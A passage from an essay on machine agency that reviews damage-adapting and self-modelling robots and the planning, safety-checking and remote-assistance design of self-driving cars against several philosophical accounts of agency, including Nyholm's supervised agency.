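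Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can depend on how we describe it. We could draw its boundary around the sensor and switch, or include the heater. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our diagram. Its goal might be a comfortable room, but a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C also behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to appear to be a rock. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face the same problem, because any behaviour is optimal for a system that values every outcome equally. The thermostat adapts if we count any change in its output as adaptation, but not if we describe it as following one fixed rule.

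The last argument applies to an adaptive controller too. Its gain changes, but the rule for changing the gain stays the same. Even the route planner is a fixed function from maps, loads and destinations to routes. All three systems are therefore adaptive in one frame and not adaptive in another.

Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame, but it is still a fact that a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Some frames are much better than others for a given purpose. A boundary that included half of the cart's motor and a piece of the floor would be useless for predicting where the cart will go. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing frames, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide one. They also say that they have not yet defined a frame mathematically,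 so the comparison with physics is only an analogy.

Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute the argument's first step, because they think a cell defines its own boundary without an observer. Abel and colleagues could answer that a frame doesn't depend on anyone adopting it, just as the train would be moving relative to the track even if nobody measured it.

The tests give these results for the three systems, if we choose frames in the way that people usually do:

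| | Thermostat | Adaptive controller | Forward-searching planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Adds nothing | Saves a little calculation | Predicts choices in new situations |
| Agents and devices | Probably a device | Depends on which devices the observer considers | An agent, after enough new cases |
| Change of policy | Fails | Passes for some changes | Passes for changes that reach its model |
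| Wilson and colleagues' three criteria | Has a target but no predictions | Has a target, but compares no predictions | Comes closest |
| Abel and colleagues' four conditions | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

The planner does best on every test where the systems differ, but this only modestly supports calling it an agent. Researchers designed most of these tests to fit cases that already seemed clear, such as people, who are agents, and rocks, which are not. The tests also leave out much of what other views of agency require. Someone who thinks agents must reflect on their motives, or have needs of their own, could accept every entry in the table and still deny that the planner acts.

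## Robots that adapt to damage and model their own bodies

When a walking robot loses part of a leg, its old gait stops working, but it can find a new one with or without working out what has happened to its body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson published an experiment with a four-legged robot that worked out how its body had changed. Some years later, Antoine Cully and colleagues experimented with a six-legged robot that recovered without identifying the damage. Someone who saw both robots limp and then walk again could not tell from this which of them had a model of its changed body.

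### A robot that infers its own shape

The four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its program could simulate bodies with eight limbs, but it had no information about how the robot's own limbs fitted together. To find this out and then learn to walk, it followed these steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records the resulting tilt.
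2. The program builds 15 candidate models of the body and adjusts them to fit the measurements so far.
3. It searches for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program improves the candidates using the new measurement.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate model and simulates many gaits with it.
6. The robot performs the gait that works best in simulation.

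The third step reduces the number of physical trials. Suppose one candidate has a lower right leg 10 cm long and another has one 5 cm long. If both predict a tilt of 2 degrees when the robot bends its left leg, that movement can't distinguish them. But if they predict 12 and 6 degrees when it pushes down with its right leg, a sensor reading of 7 is good evidence for the shorter leg. Like a dual controller, the robot acts partly to learn. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't perform hundreds of thousands of trials to recover from damage, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His program ran about 250,000 simulations but needed only 16 movements of the real robot.

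Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that used random movements. One made all 16 movements before building any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. In 30 runs of each, the full method found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times, fewer than half, while the others found it 7 and 8 times. That difference could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the models' average error, which was 7.3 cm for the full method and 9.6 and 9.7 cm for the others. To produce gaits, the researchers chose the run whose candidate models agreed most and used its best model. The real robot then moved forward fairly consistently, though not exactly as far as the model predicted.

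When the robot lost the lower part of a leg, the program started modelling again. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the other methods. The program then planned a new gait, and the robot moved forward again. The researchers had made this second round of modelling easier by fixing the arrangement of limbs the program had already found, so that it could change only their sizes.

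### A robot that searches a map of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a camera for estimating its speed. Before the robot was damaged, their program made a map of possible gaits in simulation. The map sorts gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground. Each leg has five possible values, from never to always, so the map has 5⁶ = 15,625 places.

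The program first tried 400 random gaits on a simulation of the undamaged robot. It then repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed some of its settings at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if its place on the map was empty or held a slower one. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks, the map held about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

A fall in the real robot's speed starts a second procedure:

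1. The program selects the gait with the highest predicted speed, adding a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain.
2. The robot tries this gait for five seconds and measures its speed.
3. The program corrects its prediction for this gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits.
4. It stops if some gait it has tried reaches at least 90 percent of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait. Otherwise it selects another.

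After one test of a gait *a*, and ignoring errors of measurement, the new prediction for any gait *x* is

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *a*)[*m*(*a*) − *P*(*a*)]

where *P* is the simulated speed, *m* is the measured speed, and *k* is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. For example, the map might predict 0.30 metres per second for a gait that reaches only 0.10 on the damaged robot. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a predicted speed of 0.28 then drops to 0.18. A completely different gait stays at 0.25, so the robot tries that one next. If it reaches 0.23 and no other prediction is higher, the search ends after two trials.

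Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared the gaits it found with a standard gait in which the robot always stands on at least three legs. The speeds for the new gaits are medians:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | New gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
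| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The researchers also tested the method on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. It succeeded in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs for the other two. In those cases the map did not contain the postures that would have worked, and the method can't find behaviours outside it.

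### What recovery shows about self-models

Both the first robot and the six-legged one used a model. Engineers weighed the six-legged robot's parts to build the simulator, so its map depends on a model of its undamaged body. Cully and colleagues describe the simulator and the method for correcting predictions as two forms of predictive model. But after the damage, the program corrects only its predictions about speed. It doesn't update the simulated body or record that a leg is missing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) explains that such methods assume a robot can recover without a diagnosis.

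After the six-legged robot lost a middle leg, many of the gaits with high predicted speeds in its corrected map hardly used that leg. An engineer could therefore guess from the map which leg was missing, but the program uses the map only to compare gaits. The four-legged robot's model, unlike this map, includes leg lengths, and if an engineer changed one, the robot's program would plan gaits for a different body.

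Recovery from damage is therefore not evidence that a robot has a model of its damaged body, and the same is true of animals. According to the science journalist Peter Weiss, Lipson suggested that the 2006 robot might help researchers investigate whether people and other animals use abstract representations of their bodies. The robot shows that such a representation could help an injured animal walk. But a dog that learns to run on three legs might instead be trying different movements and keeping those that work, which is how Cully and colleagues describe injured animals.

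A body model can still be useful for more than recovery. The four-legged robot's program could in principle use its model to plan a turn, whereas the speeds in the six-legged robot's map only rank gaits for walking forward. The arm's map is more flexible because it stores where each posture puts the gripper. If someone moves the bin, the program can calculate which posture brings the gripper closest to the bin's new position without making another map. In terms of the lever and the chain, the walking map is like a list of stored values, while the arm's map links actions to outcomes. Cully and colleagues' method works with both kinds of map, so knowing that a robot recovers this way doesn't show whether it searches forward.

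### Learning a body from video

Early self-models of this sort represented only what a particular task required. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) gives Bongard and colleagues' use of tilt angles as an example, and describes a later move towards modelling the whole body. Lipson has continued this work with models that learn from video.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson filmed robot arms with four joints using a single camera. For each image, the program had the joint angles and a silhouette of the arm. It learned to predict, for any point in space and any set of joint angles, whether the arm would occupy that point and whether the camera could see it there. To train the program, the researchers combined its predictions into an image and compared that image with the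 real silhouette. They used 10,000 images for training and validation and another 2,000 for testing.

The program could then plan with the model by adjusting the joint angles in simulation until the predicted tip of the arm was at the desired point. The real arm followed a spiral this way. The program also planned movements around obstacles whose positions it had in advance.

To simulate damage, Hu and colleagues replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one. The program's predicted images no longer matched the camera's, which showed that something had changed. They then retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images, after which its predictions matched the bent arm. The arm learned about its body only partly by watching itself, because the researchers had built the rotations of the first two joints into the model. They also kept the camera in a fixed place and painted the arm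 so that the program could separate it from a plain background.

They measured recovery by how well the predicted images matched the real ones, which later work shows can be misleading. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that were identical except for the positions and directions of the joint axes. They produced images of similar quality, but one model misplaced the end of the arm by 34.2 mm on average and the other by 2.5 mm. The robot can't detect such an error by checking its plans against its own model, because both models predicted that the arm would arrive within about 0.03 mm of its targets. When the arm moved, it missed by 7.6 mm with one model and 2.3 mm with the other.

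Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model for control needs an independent check on where the body is. They got a better model by adding measurements of the end of the arm. They also built such a model for a real arm with six joints. When it predicted where the end of the arm was, its median error was 6.4 mm, while the standard model's was 11.7 mm even after calibration. Their method needs less from engineers in some ways than Bongard and colleagues' method, since it has no built-in description of the robot's shape, but they told the program which joints were connected to each other.

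### Proposed tests of an artificial self

A robot could have an accurate model of a body without treating that body as its own. In *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) review research on how robots might acquire a minimal self, which combines a sense of agency with a sense of body ownership. They propose measuring it by prediction error. As a first approximation, the better a robot predicts the consequences of its own actions, the stronger its sense of agency and ownership. Researchers could then compare the "self-ness" of two robots, or of one robot over time. The self would include the movements and sensations that the robot predicts well enough. Its boundary could shift as the robot's body changed or the robot learned new skills, and the tolerance for errors could depend on the situation.

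One difficulty is that a robot can predict badly and still be in control. Hafner and colleagues describe a two-wheeled robot that learned to predict the noise of its motors on a flat floor. Its predictions got worse when it drove over a ramp. The simplest version of their measure would give it a weaker sense of agency there, although it was driving itself as before. A tolerance that varies with the situation might correct for this, but someone would have to decide how much prediction error to allow on a ramp.

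Good prediction also doesn't require a model of one's body. In the gait-map example, the first prediction is wrong by 0.20 metres per second and the second by only 0.02. If speed counts as a consequence of the robot's actions, the robot's score improves, although its program still contains no information about the missing leg. A robot that switches on a lamp could predict the light perfectly, but the lamp isn't part of its body. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary doesn't clearly separate agency from ownership. They also leave open which senses to include and how to deal with delays, and they think researchers are far from establishing whether artificial agents can have subjective experience.

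*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of a minimal self, the ability to pick out one's own body, in a humanoid robot with 29 joints. For each image from an outside camera, a program received the robot's joint angles, the direction it was facing, and two silhouettes. One silhouette was the robot's and the other belonged to a person or another robot, but the training data did not identify which was which. The program learned by matching joint angles with silhouettes, since the angles at a given moment should fit one of the silhouettes from that moment but are unlikely to fit silhouettes from other times.

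In new images, the program chose the right silhouette 99.7 percent of the time when the other silhouette was a person's. With an identical robot's silhouette instead, which the researchers tested only in simulation, it was right 99.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which received the scene and the joint angles but no such training, scored between 43 and 63 percent; guessing would give about 50 percent.

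The program then learned a three-dimensional model of the robot's body from the silhouettes it had chosen. With this model, the robot brought its hand close enough to a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues also trained models with some of the silhouettes deliberately swapped. When half of them were wrong, the overlap between predicted and real silhouettes fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. A robot that learns its shape this way must therefore first pick out the right body.

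Chen and colleagues define the self as the visible body that changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. By this definition the robot identifies itself, but the test is limited. One of the two silhouettes was always the robot's, so the experiment never tested whether the program could recognize that the robot was out of view. If two identical robots moved in perfect step while facing the same way, the program would have no basis for choosing between them. The program also uses joint angles, not motor commands, so if a person bent the robot's arm, the angles would still match the silhouette. The experiment therefore tests whether the robot can tell which body is its own, but doesn't test whether it can tell which movements it has made.

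### How each view would classify the two robots

On the executive-loop view, the four-legged robot is a good candidate for agency. Its program builds a model, predicts the results of different gaits and selects one, which the robot then performs. The main doubt is whether a model of a body on a bare floor meets Adlam and colleagues' requirement for a world model. The six-legged robot also compares the predicted results of actions, including gaits it never tries, so it seems to have the ability Davoody Beni considers essential. But its map doesn't represent the robot's place in the world, so the robot probably fails Adlam and colleagues' first condition. It is also unclear whether looking up a speed that researchers calculated in a simulator weeks earlier counts as modelling an outcome.

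Butlin would probably exclude both robots. The four-legged robot improves its model using tilt measurements, not how well it has walked. The six-legged robot learns from its speed, but its program treats every gait as a separate trial, so it never learns that one action is useful because it makes another possible. Räz's weaker condition, that the mechanism must come partly from learning, seems to allow both.

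A deflationist would say that both robots are familiar types of adaptive controller. The four-legged robot's program resembles an indirect method, since it estimates the body before calculating a gait. The six-legged robot's program is closer to a direct method, since it adjusts the robot's behaviour without estimating what has changed. The deflationist would deny that either robot acts, but would still need to explain why selecting a gait for its predicted result isn't acting.

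Neither robot reflects on its motives. The four-legged robot's program compares 15 descriptions of the robot's own limbs and rejects those that fit badly, but it has no way to assess or reject the goal of walking forward. It remains uncertain whether this means that the robot can't act, or only that it lacks the fuller agency of a person.

Those who think agency requires a bodily sense of agency would have reason to exclude both robots, even if a machine's sense of agency could be just a calculation. Both programs compare predictions with measurements, but neither distinguishes what the robot did from what happened to it. If someone pushed the four-legged robot during a test, its program would treat the extra tilt as evidence about the shape of the robot's body. If someone carried the six-legged robot forward, its program would attribute the speed to the gait. Engineers could add a check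 for such interference, but it would then be unclear whether the view requires anything more.

Neither robot has needs of its own in the enactivist sense. The six-legged robot adapts to losing a leg only if the loss reduces its measured speed, so it wouldn't start to adapt if it lost a leg while standing idle. The four-legged robot comes slightly closer to having needs, since unexpected sensor readings can make its program start modelling again. But it does nothing to protect or repair its legs, and its parts would last just as long if it never walked again.

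On Tomasello's scheme, both robots have something like an executive tier, because their programs compare possible actions. Dung's dimensions might not rank either robot above the other. The four-legged robot seems to have more autonomy in one respect, because it learns its shape from its own experience. The six-legged robot might score higher for goal-directedness, because it kept walking after several kinds of damage, but this may only be because researchers tested it more widely.

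Dennett's test is whether it helps to treat the robots as wanting to walk forward. Treating them this way lets an observer predict that each will replace a gait that no longer works, but not which gait it will use next. An observer without access to their programs would probably find this approach about equally useful for both robots, and so would have no reason to call only one of them an agent.

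## Self-driving vehicles

A driverless taxi has to predict the behaviour of other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians as well as its own motion, whereas a walking robot on a laboratory floor has to predict little besides its own body. The taxi also has to select an action before its predictions go out of date. Developers' documents describe something close to the executive loop in these vehicles, but they omit some of the details on which the dispute about agency depends.

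### From sensors to steering

CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which reprints a text by the robotaxi company Zoox, divides the driving software into localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds even in rain or fog. Perception software combines these signals and identifies objects such as a van or a kerb. Localisation software finds the car's position on a detailed stored map. Waymo treats the map as only one of its inputs, because a detour or a temporary stop sign may be missing from it.

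Prediction software then estimates what other road users will do next. Planning software selects a trajectory, which specifies the car's intended position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. Control software adjusts the steering, motor and brakes to follow that trajectory.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a slower process that works alongside this fast one. A vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge learned from text and pictures, looks for unusual situations. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

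Separate software checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception system, so it may detect an object that the main software missed. The Next Web (2026) reports that it can reject a plan. Waymo's cars have a similar layer that tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws. The hardware also has backups. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computers that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other has a fault. Fox News reports that a secondary computer can also bring the car to a safe stop, and that the car has backup brakes and steering.

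Engineers call the aim of such a stop a minimal risk condition. Pulling off the road usually achieves it, but stopping in traffic may not. During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this shows why the standard definition needs a minimum requirement. He distinguishes between cars that simply pause where they are and cars that keep moving safely, or reach a minimal risk condition, while they wait for remote help.

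Remote help usually consists of advice. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff answer requests from the car, which can use or reject their suggestions. About 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Messages from a car to staff abroad typically took 250 milliseconds. Even if they replied instantly, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 10 metres before the reply arrived, so they could not steer it through fast traffic. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States could move a stopped car. However, Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

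### World models on the road and in the office

Waymo uses the term "world model" for two things. The first is the large AI model behind its driving software, from which it derives smaller models that run in the car. These predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories. The second is the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data for simulations (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can use it to simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had kept going.

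The second use clearly involves modelling the outcomes of actions that the car never took. But the engineers run these simulations on the company's computers, not in the car while it waits at a junction. The simulations therefore don't show that the car can model the outcomes of its own actions, which Davoody Beni argues is essential to agency.

Waymo trains its driving software in simulation by reinforcement learning, so the simulations affect how its vehicles drive. This training requires the other simulated vehicles to react to what the software does. In a replay of recorded traffic they don't, so if the car brakes sharply, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it. In what Waymo calls closed-loop simulation, the other vehicle brakes too, and the software can learn how its actions affect traffic. It might learn a model that it can use for forward search, or only a habit of braking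 earlier.

### Generating and scoring trajectories

In a modular system, engineers build perception, prediction and planning as separate programs that pass readable results to one another. In an end-to-end system, they train everything from sensor input to driving output together, so training can adjust any part in response to a driving error. Waymo trains its components together but also makes them produce explicit lists of objects and lanes, which its safety checks can use.

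Waymo rejects pure end-to-end systems because it is hard to find out how they reach their decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, adds in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo the consequences. Waymo competes with companies that rely on such systems, so it has an interest in saying this. Aurora, another developer, doubts that any system will turn out to be purely end-to-end.

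We can't tell from how engineers train a system whether it compares options. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2016 NVIDIA paper, described a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands without proposing alternatives. But the end-to-end model in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, 2026) generates several candidate trajectories and predicts scores for each, such as one for safety and one for efficiency. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a similar division, in which one part proposes behaviours and another ranks them. A Motional planner also generates and ranks trajectories, using what the company's prediction model has learned.

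Kirby's scorer learns to imitate a reference scorer, so it might rate a trajectory as dangerous without predicting what would happen on it. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of forward search. Its planner finds a set of safe trajectories using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions and concentrates on the most promising branches. A second program then picks the most human-like trajectory from the set, using a scoring function learned from human driving.

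### A merge into traffic

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a motorway slip road that will soon end. A van is level with it in the nearest motorway lane. The car's prediction software gives a probability of 0.7 that the van will keep its speed and 0.3 that it will slow down to make room. The planner compares three trajectories. The penalties in the table combine danger, delay and discomfort. All the numbers in this example are invented.

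| Trajectory | Cost if the van keeps its speed | Cost if the van slows | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up and merge ahead | 40 | 2 | 28.6 |
| Ease off and merge behind | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Stop at the end of the slip road | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The planner selects merging behind because its expected cost, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8, is the lowest. Half a second later, the van has begun to slow down, and the software raises the probability that it is making room to 0.9. Merging ahead now has an expected cost of 5.8, against 14 for merging behind, so the planner selects merging ahead instead. But the collision checker might reject any trajectory with more than a 5 percent chance of cutting closely in front of another vehicle. There is still a 10 percent chance that the van will keep its speed, so the checker would reject the new plan and the car would merge behind.

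Predicting the van's motion, scoring each trajectory and comparing the scores are the steps of forward search. Following the selected trajectory is tracking control. If the trajectory specifies 19 metres per second after one second and the car is doing 19.4, the controller brakes a little harder. If the car has drifted 10 centimetres to the left, the controller steers right. Like the feedback cart, the controller reduces an error, and it does not evaluate the decision to merge behind the van. Engineers could use model predictive control for this step, but it would then search only for the best way to follow the trajectory.

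The table uses the same probabilities for every trajectory, as if the van's driver couldn't see the car. But the driver might be more likely to slow down if the car speeds up. If that raised the probability of slowing down from 0.3 to 0.5, the cost of merging ahead would fall from 28.6 to 21. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a Waymo model that predicts the movements of several road users together, treating traffic as a conversation and each trajectory as a sentence. A planner needs such predictions to work out the full consequences of its actions, which include other people's reactions.

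Wrong predictions can make a car drive dangerously. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, published by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, states that at over 40 miles per hour, a Zoox car running older software could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle that crept out of a driveway and then stopped. The Zoox car might then be unable to avoid a collision. The merge example shows how such an error can affect a decision. Suppose the van is equally likely to slow down or keep its speed, but the software puts the probability of slowing down at 99 percent. The planner scores merging ahead at 2.4 and merging behind at 14.9, where lower is better, so it chooses to merge ahead. The correct scores are 21 and 10, which favour merging behind. The recall is also some evidence that these predictions guide the car's choices, much as changing the length of the ramp on the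 route-planning cart's map changes the cart's route.

### An architecture modelled on animals

Engineers in the European project Dreams4Cars based a driving system on the way animals seem to select actions. They drew on the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's hypothesis that the brain prepares many possible actions at once and lets them compete. Da Lio, Donà and colleagues (2020), in *Agent Architecture for Adaptive Behaviours in Autonomous Driving*, describe a grid with 41 settings for steering and 41 for acceleration or braking, which gives 1,681 possible actions at each moment. For each intention *i*, such as staying in lane or moving left, every action *a* has a value *s*ᵢ(*a*), which is the value of the best trajectory that begins with it. The overall value of the action is

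*s*(*a*) = max over *i* of *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ(*a*)

where *w*ᵢ is a weight that favours or discourages an intention.

For example, suppose the best action for staying in lane has a value of 6 and the best action for moving left has a value of 5. With both weights at 1, the car stays in lane. If the weight for moving left rises to 1.3, the value of that action becomes 6.5 and the car moves left. If a motorcycle is approaching in the left lane, the system sets the value of any action likely to cause a collision to 0. No weight can raise that value above 0, so traffic rules and preferences can influence the choice without overriding this protection.

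If a self-driving system always takes the action with the highest value, sensor noise can keep reversing its choice when two actions are almost equal. The system can instead gather evidence until one action is clearly ahead. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, this delayed the return to the right lane by 100 to 150 milliseconds but stopped the steering from oscillating. Tests of the manoeuvre in a real Jeep used only the simpler rule.

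They then simulated 100 drives of 5 kilometres on a three-lane motorway with random traffic. In half of the drives, the system gave extra weight to a faster lane before slow traffic held the car up. This reduced the share of time it spent following another vehicle from 74.5 to 50.5 percent and raised its average speed from 96.7 to 109.5 kilometres an hour. Both versions had the same animal-like architecture, so these large improvements show that planning lane changes early is useful. A conventional planner might have gained as much from it.

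In *Complex self-driving behaviors emerging from affordance competition in layered control architectures*, Da Lio, Cherubini and colleagues later simulated a merge. Two motorway vehicles were on course to hit the car, so the system lowered the value of actions that would lead to a collision. This left slowing down as the only good way to stay in the lane. As a gap opened, the car sped up and merged. Nobody had programmed a rule for merging, yet the car adapted its speed in all the conditions that other researchers had used to test a special merging algorithm. In another simulation, it waited at a green light for a pedestrian who was crossing illegally, whereas a conventional program set off and then had to brake. Da Lio and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal because they had only six examples and could compare their system with only one conventional program.

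This system predicts the paths of obstacles, but it gets the values of its actions from learned associations and works out only the selected trajectory in detail. In this respect it resembles the learner with stored values for the lever and the chain. However, it has some of the flexibility of forward search, because it can change its choice as soon as the weights change, without learning new values. This flexibility doesn't depend on its resemblance to a brain, since a conventional planner could also score trajectories separately for each intention and change the weights.

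### Where the engineering decides the verdict

On the executive-loop view, Tomov and colleagues' planner is a strong candidate for agency because a car that uses it has a position on a map, compares possible futures and carries out the one it selects. The NVIDIA network doesn't qualify because it makes no such comparison. Kirby's model is harder to classify, since it compares candidates but may only recognise good and bad ones. Waymo's posts describe how its cars generate and check trajectories, but don't explain whether the cars predict the results of several trajectories and compare them. An engineer with access to the software could check this.

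For Butlin, whether the software is an agent depends on how it learned. Waymo's reinforcement learning gives rewards and penalties for driving in simulation, which seems to be the kind of learning he requires. But the company's largest models are too big for a car, so it trains smaller ones to reproduce what they do. Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it only learned to copy a reinforcement learner, so the software in the car could be an agent only if it also went through reinforcement learning itself.

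Waymo describes a cycle in which its systems find examples of poor driving, generate better alternatives, retrain the software and test it before release. The car's feedback controller runs continuously, but this learning happens between releases. In the narrow sense of the term, the company and its fleet together resemble an adaptive controller more than a single car does on one journey, so the deflationist's description also needs qualifying.

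Autonomy in Dung's sense means acting without prompting or help, so the cars' autonomy depends partly on how often they need advice. Markey's office asked seven companies how often this happens, and all refused to disclose it.

### Where only the definition decides

Self-driving cars monitor themselves more than any of the warehouse carts do. Their software represents the car's position, shape and movement, and it detects faults in its computers and batteries. The trajectory check goes further, because it assesses a decision before the car acts on it. But it applies standards set by developers, and although it can reject a dangerous route to the airport, it can't evaluate whether to go there. Waymo also has a separate AI critic that looks for poor driving, and engineers use its findings to improve the software. Even if we count the critic as part of the system, it assesses how well the car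 drives, not why it drives. Those who think full agency requires reflection on motives would deny that the car has it, however good these checks became.

Whether temperature and battery sensing count as interoception also depends on the definition. Waymo uses the car's liquid cooling system to keep its computers working in the heat of Phoenix. EVMagz, a trade site, says that Zoox's robotaxi can pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors if a battery fails. A battery reading that makes the car pull over regulates its behaviour, so by Candia-Rivera's distinction it is more than telemetry. But if "interoception" means signals that contribute to an experience of the body, showing that a car has it would require evidence that fault logs don't provide.

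The homeostatic criteria, which require an agent to have needs of its own, are harder for the car to meet. When its battery fails, it pulls over mainly to protect people. If it could avoid a pedestrian only by wrecking itself against a wall, its developers would want it to do so, provided the passengers would be safe. An animal may also sacrifice itself for others, but its body makes and repairs itself, whereas people build and repair the car.

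People also set the car's goals. A passenger enters the destination, and developers decide how to weigh safety, speed and comfort. Aurora describes its aim as ensuring that "the AI does what we want it to do". Tomov and colleagues' planner is a partial exception, because it learned its scoring function from human driving, so engineers didn't have to write down every preference. But they still decided that it should drive like a person. Enactivists and Butlin would still disagree about whether any of these goals could be the car's own, however much they knew about the planner.

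Tomasello groups self-driving cars with thermostats. Judged by his own account of the executive tier, however, a car that simulates several trajectories and holds back all but one does something a thermostat can't.

### Nyholm's supervised agency

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed a different account of these vehicles in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He was responding to the worry that automation creates responsibility gaps. If a car makes its own decisions and kills someone, it may seem that neither the car nor any person is to blame. Nyholm thinks this worry often rests on a picture of the car as acting alone. He distinguishes four kinds of agency, each of which a system may have only within a limited domain:

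- Basic agency is pursuing goals on the basis of representations of the world.
- Principled agency is doing so within certain rules or principles.
- Supervised and deferential agency also involves an authority who oversees the system and can stop it or take over.
- Responsible agency requires being able to understand criticism, and to defend one's actions or change them in response.

He argues that self-driving cars have supervised and deferential agency but not responsible agency. They pursue a destination while following traffic rules, and people oversee them. Because people lead this collaboration, we should look for responsibility among them. He compares this to an adult who starts a bank robbery and gets a child to do most of the work, where the adult is to blame even though the child acts. The driver is an important supervisor in a car that requires one to watch the road, but the people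 who monitor and update the car matter more when it carries only passengers.

One objection is that the supervision may be too weak. Waymo's remote staff don't watch a car continuously and couldn't intervene during the few seconds of a merge. Nyholm can reply that supervising a system doesn't require controlling every movement. The company can still change the software or withdraw the fleet after a bad merge. This makes the company's role clear over months, but during the merge the car selects a trajectory without any person's help.

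Roos de Jong raised another problem in a 2020 reply to Nyholm. Even if the car doesn't act alone, several people may be involved without obviously collaborating, and it may remain unclear how to divide responsibility among them. For example, the report from Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant gave the information, other staff designed the software that accepted it, and managers decided how to train assistants. Nyholm's account implies that we should look at these people, but not how much blame each deserves.

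The word "collaboration" is also doubtful. When people collaborate, each usually understands that they share a goal, and nothing in a self-driving car's route planning requires this. A deflationist could say that people simply use the car, as they use a lift. Much of Nyholm's conclusion about responsibility would still hold, because people are also responsible for the tools they design and supervise. His argument therefore gives a good reason not to blame the car, but only limited support for calling it an agent. The main support for that claim is his definition of basic agency, which requires less than the executive-loop view does, since a system can pursue a goal using representations without comparing alternatives.

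### The driver's sense of agency

If a human supervisor is to share responsibility for what a car does, it matters whether she is still paying attention. Research on the sense of agency in automated driving deals with this problem. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reviews studies of how far people feel in control when a machine does part of the driving. These studies don't test whether the car has any experience of control.

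In one driving simulator, the system corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road, but drivers still reported feeling less in control than when they drove manually. In an aircraft simulator, participants changed course to avoid other aircraft while the amount of automation varied. With more automation, the interval between their key press and its result seemed longer, which suggests weaker intentional binding. Another study found that drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency. Wen and colleagues think this was probably because the drivers weren't prepared to move and needed time to switch tasks, though a weaker sense of agency is another possible explanation.

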